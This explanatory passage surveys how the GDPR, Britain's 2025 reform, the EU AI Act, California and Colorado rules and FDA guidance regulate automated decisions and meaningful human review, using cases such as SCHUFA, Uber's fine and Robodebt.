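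In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

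Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because of two late payments and would have approved it without them. She can check whether the payments were hers, and an expert can test the lender's statement by removing them from her data and running the system again. This works even for a model too complex for anyone to follow, provided the company has kept the version it used. But several changes might have reversed the refusal, and the company chooses which one to mention. It could cite the late payments and leave out her postcode, although a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

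A company can't automatically refuse to explain a decision by citing trade secrecy. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Neither American case had a satisfactory review of this kind. Nobody examined COMPAS for Loomis, and the teachers' expert saw too little of EVAAS to recalculate a score. The process takes time. In the Austrian case, which concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, the court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in early 2022 and received the answers three years later.

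## What does the law require of automated decisions?

The Austrian ruling gave the phone customer a right to an explanation. The law behind it, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also limits when a company may leave a decision to a computer. Britain, California, Colorado and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have related rules. As of December 2026, most of these rules govern procedure. They determine whether an organisation must tell people about its software, involve a human or reconsider a refusal. The organisation still decides what makes a good borrower or a suitable employee.

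| Rules | What triggers them | What they demand | Who enforces them | Standard for the decision itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with serious effects and no meaningful human part in it | A permitted reason, and usually human intervention on request | National data protection authorities and courts | No |
| Britain's 2025 reform | The same kind of decision | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and courts | No |
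| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI for a listed use, such as hiring, or in certain regulated products | Design for human oversight, and "appropriate" accuracy | National authorities, from December 2027 | Partly |
| California | A significant decision without human involvement | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal | The state privacy agency and attorney general | Only in some exceptions |
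| Colorado | Output that materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, disclosure, correction of data and some human review | The attorney general, once a court order allows it | No |
| FDA rules on medical software | Software for clinicians that fails any of four criteria | Controls that depend on risk, often including review before sale | The FDA | Yes, for how well the product performs |

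### Europe's rule against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody has objected. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

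Because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, a company might try to avoid it by paying somebody to click "confirm". Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", as *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, records. If an employee routinely applies the computer's profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to be real, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

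Article 22 does not limit how cautious a lender may be. One bank can refuse everyone with a 5% risk of default while another accepts a 15% risk, and both can comply.

### When a score counts as the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German applicant, known in the case as OQ, could not get a loan because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

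In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would otherwise have owed no explanation because it had not refused the loan.

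The ruling brings some decision support within Article 22, even when a bank employee formally makes the decision. But the court set no figure for how "strongly" the decision must depend on the score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies on them strongly enough. If a bank refuses 60 of them after reading their files, someone would have to find out how much the score contributed. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a care management algorithm that one hospital used both to qualify patients automatically and to prompt doctors to consider enrolling them. If European law had applied, the scores that qualified patients automatically would have been much easier to call decisions than those that only prompted doctors.

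### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began in France with complaints from 171 drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

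Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The authority found that the software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently removed some of them. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant because drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

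Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one of the five years and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it understates how many people the case concerns. The dispute over whether permanent removals were automated matters more, because if staff really reviewed them, that part of the Article 22 finding would fail.

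An earlier Dutch judgment shows that the people carrying out such a review must play a real part in the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims from drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made those decisions, but the court was not satisfied that their part was much more than symbolic.

The authority did not need to determine whether any driver had cheated, because a driver who had taken detours to raise fares was entitled to the same procedure as an honest one. Uber can still set its own minimum rating.

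### Britain's 2025 reform

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general prohibition on significant automated decisions. Since the change took effect in February 2026, a company may make most of these decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. An automatic suspension like Uber's could therefore be lawful in Britain today, as long as the driver received these safeguards.

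The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the regulator's own test, under which involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Involvement is not meaningful if the person applies the output without considering whether it is appropriate.

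When the ICO examined recruitment software, most employers said they used the tools only as decision support, but the evidence it saw indicated that many of those decisions were solely automated in practice. An employer that mistakenly thinks a person makes its decisions has no reason to offer applicants the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions that use personal data, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI systems used in making them. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes most software for choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit or deciding who receives public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products. These requirements apply even if a person makes the final decision.

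Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

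Article 15 comes closer to setting a standard for the decision itself by requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the manufacturer must state in the instructions. But the Act sets no minimum, and a hiring tool could meet the requirement by accurately predicting supervisors' biased ratings. The manufacturer may detect this bias when it examines the training data, as the Act separately requires, but it still chooses what the tool predicts.

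The Act also bans some uses altogether. Since February 2025, for example, it has prohibited using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them or their personality traits. Having a manager approve each prediction would not make the system lawful.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Until the hiring duties start, Article 22 remains the main European rule that a rejected job applicant can rely on, and it covers fewer decisions than the high-risk duties will.

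### A reviewer with 200 recommendations a day

California's rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover software only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

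A reviewer at a large lender who approves 200 loan recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, even if she takes no breaks.

Her speed has little to do with whether she can interpret the output. If the screen shows a score of 70, she needs to know whether that means a 70% chance of repayment or a better score than 70% of applicants. She also needs to know when the score is unreliable. Good training could teach her this, however many files she handles.

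Her authority depends on how the lender treats her when she uses it. Her job description may allow her to reverse any recommendation, but she has little practical power to disagree if each reversal takes 20 minutes of paperwork and counts against a daily target of 200.

The analysis is the hardest part to satisfy. If every file contains bank statements that take ten minutes to read, 200 files would take more than 33 hours, so she could not have read them all in a day. But if 170 are simple applications that take a minute each and the other 30 take ten minutes each, the total is 470 minutes, which just fits into her day. A regulator would therefore need to know what the files contain and which documents she opened, as well as how many files there were.

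Her record of approvals is also evidence of whether she analyses the recommendations. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, she will see about ten wrong recommendations a day. A reviewer who catches half of such errors would miss all ten on only about one day in 1,000 (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times), so a month without a single change would strongly suggest that she wasn't analysing the recommendations. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, it would be normal for her to change nothing on most days. The lender could check whether she notices errors by occasionally adding test files that contain known ones.

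If she fails any part of the test, the lender must comply with all the rules on automated decisions. It has to tell applicants about the software beforehand, explain on request how the software produced its output, and let them either opt out of automation or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. If she passes, the lender has none of these duties. The lender is the first to judge whether she passes, and applicants cannot watch her work.

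A few exceptions depend on how well the software works. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the software only to assess ability for admission or hiring, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules do not specify how accurate a hiring test must be to "work".

Earlier drafts of California's regulations would have required more. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency removed language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the required risk assessments. The agency also let businesses choose whether to adopt policies and training to ensure that their software works as intended and does not discriminate.

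### Colorado's wider net

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. To meet that test, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a person check every output does not exempt a business.

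In an example from Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), software ranks several hundred job applicants and a manager mostly interviews those at the top. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking may still have materially influenced the outcome for everyone who did not get an interview. Material influence seems the more sensible trigger for legal requirements, because an applicant ranked 300th has lost the job however carefully the manager considers the first ten.

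A business must announce that it uses such software. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. The person can correct false information and ask for "meaningful human review". The Act defines this as review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, who considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output".

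Both rights have limits. The right to correct information does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. In the earlier example of a risk tool that gave too many points for each conviction, a comparable right would let the man correct the number of convictions but not the faulty total. He would need a human review to fix that, and Colorado requires one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 19 November list the possible harm, the cost of a review and the availability of qualified staff among the factors in deciding whether a review is reasonable. A business that refuses a review must support the refusal with specific evidence.

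Colorado's 2024 law would have required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their algorithms and to assess their systems' effects every year. The legislature repealed that law before it took effect, and according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement contains neither duty. Other laws still prohibit discrimination in hiring and lending. The state's August draft rules required businesses to disclose the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that the October version dropped this as a separate requirement.

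Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. For now he can't, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law and the parties agreed to pause enforcement while the state rewrote it. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, also covers the replacement and bars him from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law.

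xAI has 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to make that request. If the period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that xAI may not file, and the order does not specify what would happen then. Businesses must still comply from 1 January. But if the court has not ruled by then and a business rejects an applicant that day without the required notice, the current order would protect it from penalties for that violation, even after enforcement begins.

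### When medical software escapes FDA review

American law treats some software as a medical device, which the FDA regulates according to its risk. Before selling a higher-risk product, the manufacturer generally has to show the FDA that the product is safe and effective, or at least equivalent to one already on the market. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to testing whether a system gives good answers. Whether clinical decision support has to pass such a test depends largely on whether a clinician can check its advice.

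A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, rather than a patient, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

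The software that read mammograms in Sweden would fail the first criterion. A program could meet all four if it recommends a lower dose for patients with weak kidneys and shows the doctor the patient's test result and the guideline it applied. The doctor can then decide whether the advice follows from them.

In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the fourth criterion. It recommends that the manufacturer describe the intended patients, the program's logic and data, and the results of any testing, and that the program show when patient information is missing. Advice for an emergency will generally not qualify, because the clinician has no time to review its basis. The revision relaxed an earlier requirement that software offer several options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that recommends one option, if only that option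 is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion is hard to apply to language models. A model can cite a guideline that supports its advice even if the advice came from something else in the notes. The doctor can still check whether the guideline justifies the treatment, which may be enough to protect the patient. But if the model overlooked a second illness, the advice could be wrong even if the cited passage is correct.

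The exemption also depends on what the manufacturer designed the software to allow, rather than on how doctors use it. Lyell's students could check every alert against a drug reference, yet wrong alerts still misled most of them. A product could meet the fourth criterion even if busy doctors almost never open the explanation, and the FDA would not have checked whether its advice was accurate.

### Does human review make bad systems acceptable?

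California and the FDA both demand less of software when a person is supposed to check its output. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required that human involvement be meaningful.

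Green argues that people generally cannot oversee algorithms as well as these policies expect, even with training or explanations. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer concerns about an unreliable or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official becomes responsible for the result, and the agency and the manufacturer avoid scrutiny of their choice to use the system. The Wisconsin justices reasoned similarly when they approved COMPAS partly because judges could disregard its scores.

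The evidence on automation bias supports the first step of Green's argument, though not as strongly as he suggests. In the Wisconsin trial, for example, the judge ordered less unnecessary bail than if every decision had followed the risk score. Green supports the second step with examples of courts and agencies that relied on human oversight to justify an algorithm. These examples make the danger credible, but they don't establish how many systems agencies would have rejected without the promise of a human check. California's definition creates the incentive he describes, since a lender with a convincing enough reviewer avoids the rules altogether.

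Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that their staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the proposal. This process would address bad proxy labels, which a reviewer can't detect from a single file. It would also take time and expertise that many agencies lack, and officials who want a system could write a one-sided case for it. Such duties are also hard to keep in law, as Colorado's repeal of its annual assessments shows.

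The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts part of this criticism but wants to improve oversight instead of replacing it. It warns that simply adding a human to the process is not enough (EDPS, 2025). Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The loan reviewer could have every legal power and still fail the third condition because she is exhausted by the 150th file, or the fourth because her bonus depends on speed.

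A checklist from the same regulator, EDPS (2026), turns such ideas into measures an auditor could check. Under the checklist, users should train on the system's known failures and learn about excessive trust in it. When the software changes, the organisation should reconsider how people oversee it, because their earlier training may no longer apply. After a failure, the organisation should investigate causes across the whole system without looking for a scapegoat. These measures are sensible, but the training trials described earlier had mixed results, so an organisation that completes the checklist still needs to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

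The case for human review is strongest for appeals. Someone who appeals can supply a fact the database lacks, such as a payment the bank recorded under the wrong name, and the reviewer can use their objection to decide where to look. The reviewer also has fewer cases than in routine checking. If the lender refuses 40 of its 200 applicants and five of them appeal, the reviewer could spend 96 minutes on each appeal in the same eight-hour day. Many requests in the Medicare pilot in Texas also succeeded only after a physician's review, though missing documents may explain some of them.

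Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the value and limits of such a review. From 2015 the government compared people's welfare payments with their annual tax records. Where it lacked details, it assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income becomes A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have claimed benefits while working. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but the new scheme left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

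Some of them appealed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He had the authority and evidence to decide correctly, and those people did not have to pay. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have been public and harder to ignore. It kept using the method on others until late 2019. A duty to investigate the system after each successful appeal, like the one in the EDPS checklist, would have given officials a reason to stop two years earlier.
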